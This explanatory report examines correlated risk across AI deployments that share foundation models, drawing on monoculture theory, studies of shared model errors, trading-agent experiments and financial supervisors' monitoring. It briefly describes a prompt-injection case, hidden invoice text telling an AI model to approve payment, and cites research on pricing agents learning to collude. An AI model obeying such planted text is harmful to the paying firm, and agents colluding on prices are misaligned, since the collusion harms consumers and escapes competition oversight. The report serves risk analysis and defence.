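# Who Is Responsible for Noticing Correlated Risks Across AI Deployments

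## What correlated AI risk is and what it takes to notice it

Correlated AI risk is the risk that many organisations' AI systems fail, fall to the same attack or act alike at the same time because they share something, often a model. A bank, a hospital group and a travel agency may each buy an assistant from a different software company, though all three assistants run on the same model from one laboratory. If a change to that model makes it misread dates, repayment deadlines, appointments and flights go wrong in the same week. The bank and the hospital each see only their own errors. Only someone who sees both sets of errors and knows that the assistants run on the same model can tell that they come from one fault.

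Several bodies watch parts of this problem. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank's regular survey of threats to the euro area's financial system, warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". By August 2026 the international Financial Stability Board (FSB), the US brokerage regulator FINRA and Canada's banking supervisor OSFI had each flagged AI as a threat to financial stability, as Randall reported in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026). They cited stretched valuations, borrowing by retail investors and cyber weaknesses, which only partly concern shared models. AI regulators, incident registers, insurers and developers cover other parts of the problem. The question for each of these institutions is whether it has a general mandate that covers all sectors.

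### Models, developers and deployers

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for the shared component. A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data, usually by predicting missing parts of it, and that many users can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The developer is the company that trains the model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its own product or operations.

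The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, calls the developer a "provider", and its nearest term to foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". It also defines a "downstream provider", a party between the developer and the deployer that builds a model into an AI system. The three software companies in the example are downstream providers, and firms like them are one reason a deployer may not know whose model it depends on.

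Bommasani and colleagues used "homogenisation" to describe how many applications come to rely on a few methods and models. They wrote that an improvement to a foundation model can benefit every application at once, but a defect can spread just as widely because adapted models inherit the flaws of the model beneath them. This creates "single points of failure".

Another common word is monoculture, which comes from farming and here means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a group's decisions can get worse when all its members adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone and there is no unexpected shock. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against condemning shared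 algorithms by a quick analogy with crop failure. They also doubt one of the usual charges, that a shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. Anyone watching for correlated risk can leave that dispute open and ask only whether many deployments would go wrong together, and how badly.

### Shared failure, shared vulnerability and synchronised behaviour

In a shared failure, a fault upstream affects every product that depends on it. For example, a developer might update a model overnight, and by morning the customer-service assistants of forty shops are quoting the wrong refund terms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists other causes, including a newly disclosed security hole in the software that serves the model and a regulator's order that takes the model off the market. It also points out that a hurricane has a name and a wind speed, whereas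 a faulty model change has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

The best-known failure of this kind came in 2024, when a faulty update to a cybersecurity product disabled about 8.5 million devices. It had no direct connection with AI, but Cueto cites it as an example in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026). Nobody needed a special institution to notice it, because the machines stopped working. A model that keeps running but gives slightly wrong answers would be much harder to spot.

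A shared vulnerability can exist for years before anything fails. Suppose a fraudster hides a line of white text in an invoice, telling any AI assistant that reads it to approve payment. If the trick works on one company's accounts assistant, it will probably work on others that use the same model. Buying different models may not be enough. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that different models can share weaknesses, since developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones and can pass on exploitable defects. AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text, can also share weaknesses when they check each other's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes groups of agents that all run on the same model. One malicious prompt or unusual case can make them all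 fail at once, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

AI agents can act in sync without any of them being at fault. If thousands of savers let AI agents manage their pensions, the agents might all read the same news and sell the same fund within a minute. Each sale could be sensible by itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents at different firms may converge on similar strategies without any collaboration, which leaves competition law with no agreement to find. The paper goes too far when it adds that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, as bank runs show, but the legal problem remains. A simpler version occurred in the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules of thumb briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026).

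These forms differ in how visible the common element is. The research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that Cueto reported distinguishes concentration, where firms rely on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where apparently separate systems have similar data, design or decision logic. Contracts can reveal concentration but not correlation, which may show up only as a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits across unconnected organisations. The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so its findings are based on expert judgement rather than a count of losses.

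### Why a firm's own checks miss the problem

If 100 firms each have a 1% chance that their AI system fails badly in a given year, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1. This is true whether the faults are independent or have a common cause, because averages add up the same way in both cases. The spread around that average, however, depends on whether the faults are independent.

Write N for the number of firms, p for each firm's chance of failure, and r for the correlation between the failures of any two firms, where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always fail together. Each firm contributes p(1−p) to the variance of the total. Each firm also forms a pair with N−1 others, and every such link adds r × p(1−p). Summing over all firms gives:

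Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

| Correlation r | Expected failures | Variance | Chance of a year with no failures | Chance of ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 37% | about 1 in 13 million |
| 0.2 | 1 | about 20.6 | about 87% | about 1 in 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 1 in 100, and then all 100 fail |

The variance follows from r alone. The two probabilities in the middle row also require an assumption about how failures cluster. Here they come from the beta-binomial distribution, which assumes that the firms' shared probability of failure varies randomly from year to year.

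Every firm observes the same 1% failure rate in every row. A firm that tested its system perfectly would find the right p but learn nothing about r, because r describes pairs of firms and the firm's records cover only itself. The whole group's track record can also mislead. If faults are independent, at least one firm fails in nearly two years out of three. At r = 0.2, most years have no failures, so an observer with a short memory might well judge the more dangerous system to be safer.

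Adding more firms does not fix this. The variance of the *share* of firms that fail is p(1−p)[r + (1−r)/N]. If r is 0, the variance approaches 0 as N grows. If r is 0.2, it never drops below 0.2 × 0.0099, or about 0.002. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, model a fleet of agents on one foundation model. They find that the average loss in the worst cases also has a floor, however large the fleet grows. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting their model to real deployments as an open problem.

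A single value of r is a simplification, since systems that look loosely linked in ordinary times can fail together under stress. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated firms that train trading agents on overlapping data towards similar goals. The correlation between the agents' positions was about the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of joint heavy losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. A supervisor who tracked only the correlation of positions would have seen almost no change.

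### Supervising firms and supervising a system

Financial regulators were debating this gap well before foundation models existed. Borio (2003) compared two approaches in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Microprudential supervision tries to limit distress at individual institutions. Macroprudential supervision tries to limit distress across the financial system because of what it costs the wider economy. Borio describes correlations between institutions as "irrelevant" to the first approach and "important" to the second.

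Borio compares the financial system to a portfolio of securities, where each security represents a firm. The microprudential supervisor cares equally about a severe loss on every security and sets controls for each one separately. The macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss on the whole portfolio is tolerable, then sets each firm's controls according to how much that firm adds to the total loss. A speech published by the BIS (2014) likens the firm-by-firm approach to imposing the same speed limit on trucks and cars, whatever the traffic conditions.

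The two approaches also differ on where risk comes from. Microprudential supervisors treat it as coming from outside the firm, but Borio argued that firms partly create it themselves. When markets fall, it can be prudent for one bank to tighten credit and sell assets, but if all banks do so, prices fall further and each may end up worse off. Sound decisions at every firm therefore do not guarantee a sound system. Both views are useful for AI. A bad model update comes from outside the firms it harms, while a wave of selling by AI agents comes from the agents' own reactions.

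The 2008 financial crisis turned this argument into policy. That November, Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009) replied in *The Global Financial Crisis* with the conclusions of a British Academy forum. There had been many risk managers, reputedly 4,000 at one large bank. Most people seemed to be doing their own jobs properly, but together their actions produced imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction".

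Governments then created bodies to watch the financial system as a whole. The G20 countries set up the FSB in 2009, and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council and the European Systemic Risk Board followed within two years. The BIS's *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* records that the FSB, the BIS and the International Monetary Fund gave the G20 three intermediate objectives for macroprudential policy, one of which was to reduce weaknesses that arise from common exposures and links between institutions. Many banks' use of the same foundation model fits that description well, but these bodies oversee only finance.

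The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but in a different sense from finance. In the Act, it means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale along the value chain. This definition includes reach but starts from what a model can do, while the financial one starts from how firms depend on one another.

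### The four requirements

To notice correlated AI risk and get it addressed, an institution needs information from across firms, a way to measure dependence, a mandate to look for the risk, and the power to act or make others act.

Noticing correlated risks across firms requires knowing which models each deployment uses. The Zurich study advises companies to map their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers. Whoever monitors these risks needs to compare maps from many companies, and the maps have to record the model as well as the task. EconoTimes reported in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) that, according to ECB research, two banks can use the same technology for different purposes and still share its risks. A register that listed only "fraud detection" and "credit scoring" would not show that link.

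Measuring correlated risk takes more than counting the firms that buy from one developer. That count is a proxy indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe directly. It reveals little about how similar rival developers' models are, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found substantial similarity among the most capable ones. That paper calls for auditing whole populations of models for correlation, as well as testing each model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* suggests another measure, the number of distinct attacks needed to compromise every model in a pool.

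A mandate assigns responsibility for looking for correlated risks. Without one, an official who has the data may have no reason, and perhaps no legal right, to compare them. Sector boundaries matter more here than they did in the 2008 financial crisis, because one model can serve both a bank and a clinic. Financial and health regulators have no general duty to collect error reports from each other's sectors.

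Of these requirements, the 2008 crisis most clearly shows the need for power to act. The BIS and the Bank of England both issued warnings beforehand, and Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that authorities also need the will to act and the right instruments. With AI, those instruments may not reach the supplier. In a policy note based on a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues write that AI suppliers probably fall outside financial regulation and often operate in another jurisdiction.

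Timing also limits that power. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot remove the lower bound on worst-case losses, and that only limits on shared dependence, set in advance, can reduce it. Their result assumes that no review can intercept an irreversible action, which will not be true of every deployment. Where it is true, the first failures come too late to serve as a warning, so a watcher has to look for shared dependence while everything still works.

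## Evidence that AI models err together and that agents act together

Anyone looking for shared dependence before it causes a failure needs to know how closely the behavior of AI systems is correlated. Some of the evidence is theoretical, and the best-known result shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan imagined two employers, each with one vacancy, who choose from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that the employers cannot see. Each employer can have its own recruiter rank the pool or buy a ranking from the only vendor of a hiring algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both employers the same list, while the recruiters make independent mistakes. The employers then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked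 candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0. A recruiter puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. With these figures, it gives the following average values for an employer's hire:

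| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Its hires are worth 63.8 on average instead of 62.1 if the rival uses a recruiter, and 61.8 instead of 61.4 if the rival uses the algorithm. Both employers therefore adopt the algorithm and average 61.8, though they would have averaged 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters.

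The loss falls on whichever employer hires second. Its own recruiter would give it a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, but the shared algorithm just gives it the next name on the same list. If the algorithm has badly underrated someone, both employers therefore pass that person over.

The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. An employer whose rival uses the algorithm would then prefer its own recruiter, because an independent opinion is valuable. If the algorithm is made more accurate, it reaches a point where that employer does equally well with either. But an employer using its own recruiter would do better still if its rival also used a recruiter, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both employers would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, each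 employer strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if neither used it.

The proof requires that an independent second opinion have value and that a weaker rival be preferable to a stronger one. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model but can fail in others. In the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a weighted draw from the remaining candidates, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In one simulation with 15 candidates, the second employer did better by using the same ranking as its rival.

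The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are also small. With three employers and four candidates, each employer got about 0.551 from the shared algorithm and 0.552 from human judgement. In another case, the loss was about 4%. The loss disappears if the algorithm is far more accurate than the recruiters. But a small loss is hard to notice because there is no sudden failure, and an employer who tested the algorithm on its own would correctly record an improvement.

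Later work makes the result look less alarming for hiring. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that welfare can improve drastically if firms take into account that their rivals see the same ranking, instead of simply following the algorithm's recommendation. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk there, but leaves open how large the loss is in other models of monoculture. The theory shows that harm is possible, but measurement is needed to determine how much real systems err together.

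### People whom every system fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for cases that every available system gets wrong. It used an audit, run from 2020 to 2022, of commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit covered three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text is positive or negative. For each task, it compared three systems on the same data, using eleven datasets across the three tasks.

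Their central tool is a "failure matrix", a table with a row for each case and a column for each system. A 1 marks an error and a 0 marks a correct result. A row of 1s is a "systemic failure", because the person has no working alternative. Average error rates don't show whether failures are systemic. If three employers each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates, each has an error rate of 20%, whether they reject the same two people or six different ones.

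On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or about 2.7% of the commands. All three failed on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, joint failure was more common than it would have been if errors were independent.

Improving individual models did little for the cases that every system got wrong. When one system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its gains came on cases that both of its rivals had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. In one dataset, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its earlier errors, none of them on cases that the other two systems had also failed. A regulator that tested each system separately would have recorded progress there, even though the people whom every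 system had failed did not benefit.

Toups and colleagues also compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on images of skin conditions and found that the dermatologists' results were more uniform. However, the models were more likely to be all right or all wrong together on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' results did not show this pattern. Replacing people with AI can therefore change who is affected by shared errors, even where it does not increase those errors overall.

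### Language models and their shared wrong answers

The systems in that audit were mostly built for single tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the general-purpose models that many products are now built on. They analyzed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

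Accurate models often agree because they are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, each question has three wrong answers, so random choice would produce agreement a third of the time, but pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

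Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on HELM. A shared architecture added nearly 8 points on the Hugging Face questions. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A deployer that replaces one leading model with another may therefore gain less variety than it expects. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for today's models.

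A Google model and a model from the company Writer stood out by giving the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Answers alone can therefore point to a possible link that no list of suppliers would include, although this figure does not prove a common origin.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so their exclusion was not necessarily unfair. The share was even higher when all employers used the same model.

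The results changed when the simulation gave each employer one job to fill and let applicants choose between offers. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the favoured candidates received many offers and could pick. Employers did worst under that arrangement. They did best with the latest model from each company, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, even though their errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

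In *Generative AI Governance*, Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues used records from eight US firms, covering 2014 to 2018, to select 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one firm. They first asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model which applicants should get a callback. Llama 2 was almost useless at this, and its errors were uncorrelated across firms. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each firm, training it further on that firm's own hiring data.

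The eight fine-tuned models performed about as well as simpler statistical models but, unlike them, tended to reject the same suitable people at different firms. This is the closest test of the arrangement that worries regulators, in which firms separately adapt one foundation model and assume that their own data makes their versions different. The findings are preliminary, and Krishnan and colleagues give no figure for the size of the effect. They also note that attacks that work on one model often work on others.

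Forecasting is a different kind of test because the right answer does not exist yet when people ask the question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If the three models' errors vary by similar amounts, averaging their forecasts is about as useful as averaging those of 1.2 independent forecasters.

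That correlation overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcomes enter both calculations. Spiro compares the models' correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

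Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers. The forecasts were also moving towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it cannot rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than these models and have less reason than most people to copy them.

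### How much agreement is too much

All these studies compare the agreement they observe with the amount they would expect, and the expected amount depends on an assumption. Suppose that two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of questions. Now suppose that half the questions are easy, with each model right 98% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 82% of the time. Each model still scores 90% overall. But both are wrong on:

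0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0164, or 1.64% of questions

The models in this example have no connection to each other. Their errors are independent within each group of questions, and the additional 0.64% arises only because some questions are harder than others. The relative gap is larger with three such models, which all fail together on about 0.29% of questions, nearly three times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent overall.

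Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much this matters in practice in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg and Raghavan had helped build the case for worrying about monoculture, Garg through *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Raghavan through the hiring theory. The three reanalyzed the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

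However, this method has no independent measure of difficulty. It counts a question as hard if many models get it wrong, so errors that all the models share are the hardest to detect, because the method attributes them to the difficulty of the questions. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models on their own. The models seemed almost uncorrelated, even though they probably have much of their training and design in common. As the researchers added other companies' models, questions that were hard only for OpenAI's models stood out, and the correlation reappeared.

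More data of the same kind will not settle the question, because Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of agreement, a complex enough baseline can make the models look independent. They advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance, include a varied set of models and check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. When they looked more closely at the two leaderboards, the Hugging Face models clustered by developer, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture. The HELM models were too alike for a firm conclusion.

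Toups and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They chose simple independence as their baseline because difficulty depends on who is attempting the task, and they had no trouble labelling the faces that all three systems misread. A case that is hard for every AI system but easy for a person is a shared weakness that a watcher would want to find.

The baseline also matters less for counting losses than for finding causes. The correlation between two models' failures is r = (chance that both fail − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where p is each model's chance of failing. In the example, r is 0.0064 / 0.09, or about 0.07. If 100 firms put the same question to 100 such models, the variance in the number of failures is about eight times what it would be if every question were equally hard. The firms face that additional risk whether or not their models share a flaw. The cause matters when choosing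 a remedy, because a firm can avoid one model's flaw by switching to another model, but switching doesn't help with a question that is hard for every model.

The calculation assumes that the firms all face the same question. If each firm draws its own question independently, question difficulty creates no correlation between their errors. Models on a leaderboard all answer the same questions, so the results are more informative about deployments with similar inputs, such as banks that all screen the same payment message, than about a bank and a clinic that use one model for unrelated work.

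### Whether shared errors do harm, and whether training can reduce them

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture, arguing that shared algorithms need not leave more people out of work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whichever candidates the employers choose. If three candidates apply to two employers with one job each, and every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings if they share one, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if they use separate ones.

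This helps to explain the two results from Kim and colleagues' simulated job market. Shared models shut more people out of interviews, but the number of jobs was fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concentrate on hiring, and their defence is weaker where one person's success does not use up a place. If every diagnostic system misses the same patient's cancer, no other patient gains a correct diagnosis as a result. Their argument is therefore less reassuring for someone overseeing hospitals or bank security checks.

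Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection, that several algorithms together contain more information than a single algorithm of equal quality. One system that combined them could match or beat the separate ones, but they doubt that anyone could build it in practice. They also think that using one algorithm helps with monitoring, because discrimination is easier to find and correct when every outcome follows from a single ranking.

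Developers may be able to make models that fail together less often. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid making the same mistakes. The simplest approach is to collect more data and train each model on a separate part. If one model has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular person, the chance that three models trained on independent samples of the same size all misjudge that person is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

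If the models have to share one sample, whether they fail on the same people depends on where their errors come from. Most training methods involve random choices, such as the order in which a model sees the data, and retraining with new choices may correct an error that stems from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works well for "replicable" methods, which nearly always produce the same model from different samples as long as the random choices stay the same. Most of the error in such a method comes from the random choices rather than the sample, so each new run is close to an independent attempt, and the chance that every run fails on the same person falls exponentially with the number of runs.

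If an error comes from the data, retraining on the same data does not help. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual career path. A sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has about a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject them all. Cutting that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues prove that some extra data is needed in the worst case. Their results cover models that sort cases into two classes. They do not apply to firms that all use the same finished model from one developer, because those firms do not train their own models.

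### Whether AI agents copy one another

The studies described so far concern models' answers, but AI agents also act, and their actions can affect one another. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, tests whether language models follow the crowd when they invest. It repeats a 2009 experiment with 32 financial professionals, replacing the people with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Herding here means ignoring the hint and copying the others.

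The language models relied on their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded their hints because of other traders' actions in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When they did, they tended to trade against the crowd. After Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, the models became more likely to copy others when that was profitable, though they remained reluctant.

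Hansen and Lee also varied the colours of the hints, which were neutral in the original experiment. Little changed when they used green for good news and red for bad, but when they reversed the colours, the models made very few rational decisions. Oddly presented data could therefore mislead many agents at once, even if none of them pays attention to the others.

Hansen and Lee say that they did not study monoculture. If pension agents all sold a fund after reading the same news, its price could collapse, but the experiment would not count this as herding because the agents had neither copied one another nor ignored private information. Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a Federal Reserve conference, asked what would count as private information for an AI agent in a real market, given that almost everything it can read is public. Liu also suggested that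 the models might have avoided herding because finance professionals had helped to train them.

Other experiments on AI traders have produced conflicting results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models usually traded close to an asset's fundamental value, in a type of experiment where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes simulated markets in which up to 1,000 agents produced bubbles, and an experiment in which similar prompts led agents to act alike. It also cites evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when their input includes them. A model that doesn't trade with the crowd may therefore still follow the same published ratings as other traders.

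Experiments that vary which models share a market could help separate these effects. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes markets with 20 agents on one model and others with 24 agents split evenly between two models, using fourteen models in all. If prices swing more in the single-model markets than in the mixed ones, the shared model is a likely cause.

Coordination can also fail when it would be useful. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared how two kinds of AI investor decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. One kind used language models, and the other used Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error. Withdrawing becomes more attractive when others do it too, as in a bank run. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but when the fund's investment could default, rare losses made them overcautious and they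 withdrew too often. This increased the risk of a run on funds that were basically sound.

The language models handled the risk of default sensibly, but even with identical instructions they held different beliefs about what the others would do. When the decision depended entirely on those beliefs, only some of the models withdrew from the fund, and the outcome was hard to predict. When each received a slightly different private signal about the fund, their beliefs converged and they acted more consistently. Agents that share a model can therefore still make different decisions, and varying their information can sometimes make them behave more alike.

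Agents can also reach agreement by watching one another. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which large groups of agents converged on one option after seeing only a stream of others' choices. The choice had no right answer and no consequences, so real incentives might strengthen or remove this tendency to converge. The agents in *Ex Machina* faced a single decision without seeing a stream of others' choices, which may explain why they failed to agree.

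Price-setting agents have stronger reasons to act together. Anand and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models learned to collude when they repeatedly set prices against each other. They also cite an earlier study in which Q-learning programs learned to collude without communicating. Collusion differs from herding because each agent benefits from keeping prices high and can learn to punish a rival that cuts its prices. Reassuring results about herding therefore do not show that AI agents will compete.

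### What ChatGPT outages reveal about traders

Nearly all these experiments took place in artificial markets, but ChatGPT outages provide some evidence from real ones. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Lin, Cheng and Zhao of Singapore Management University on eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. If investors were relying on ChatGPT, trading should have fallen while it was down.

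Trading volume dropped by roughly 10% of its average level about 30 minutes after a ChatGPT outage began. The delay suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders directly. The drop was larger for companies that had published news that day. The researchers checked that no other services had failed at the same times. The outages also began at irregular hours, so ordinary trading patterns are an unlikely explanation.

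Lin, Cheng and Zhao found a larger effect among institutional investors than among individuals. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages and their number of trades by 6.3%. Both results suggest that many unconnected investors depended on one service in 2023. They do not show that ChatGPT was steering those investors towards the same trades, because a fall in volume does not show whether the missing orders were to buy or to sell.

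### What a monitor could calculate

These methods would let a monitor measure several things, although each needs different data:

| Measurement | Data needed |
|---|---|
| How often all models fail together, against several baselines | Many models' answers to the same questions, with the correct answers |
| Whether two products may share a model | Permission to put the same questions to both products |
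| Correlation between failures at different firms | Outcomes for the same people or cases at each firm, and the model behind each decision |
| Whether trading agents act alike | Trades across firms, marked to show which came from agents and which model each agent used |
| How much activity depends on one service | Exact outage times and detailed records of activity |

Tracking how often AI models err together is already possible. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards hold the necessary answers, and they urge the people who run them to track correlation continuously. A monitor would need questions that resemble real work, a varied set of models and more than one baseline. It should not use another AI model to mark the answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate less accurate models because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake, so a monitor that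 relied on one would miss shared errors it was meant to detect.

Testing products directly could uncover shared models that firms have not disclosed or do not know about. Near-total agreement on wrong answers, as between the Google and Writer models, would give a monitor reason to ask the suppliers whether their products share a model. It would not prove that they do, since unrelated models can make the same mistakes. Tests also go out of date when a developer updates a model for all its customers, so the monitor would have to repeat them and record which version it tested.

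Linking failures across firms is much harder. Krishnan and colleagues began with 1.17 million job applications, but only 65,000 came from people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one firm in the same period. A monitor would need a lawful way to match applicants across firms and would have to know the right decision in each case, which a firm may learn only months later or never. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied correlations between firms.

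Established measures can show whether traders are acting together. The Lakonishok-Shleifer-Vishny measure, for example, compares the share of traders buying a particular stock with the share buying across the market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied this measure to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a real market. Financial authorities have the best access to trading records but still lack direct indicators of shared model use. To produce them, they would need firms to label each agent's orders with the model and version behind them.

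## Central banks and financial stability boards: surveys, indicators and warnings

Financial authorities do not yet receive trading orders labelled with the AI model that produced them, so they rely mainly on questionnaires. A central bank or supervisor asks firms how they use AI and turns the answers into indicators. If the results are worrying, it publishes a warning or changes what it expects of firms. Information about shared models can be lost at any of these steps.

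### What authorities ask, and how often

The fullest account of this work is the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which South Africa requested during its G20 presidency. In early 2025 the FSB asked its members how they track AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on financial firms' use of AI, most commonly through surveys. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none collected it more often than that. Most of the reporting was voluntary, so the firms that answered may not be typical.

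The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides more frequent data, published every two weeks, but its AI questions cover only whether a firm uses AI now to produce goods or services and whether it plans to within six months. Because they don't cover which model a firm uses, the survey would record the same increase whether a thousand lenders adopted one model in the same month or fifty different ones.

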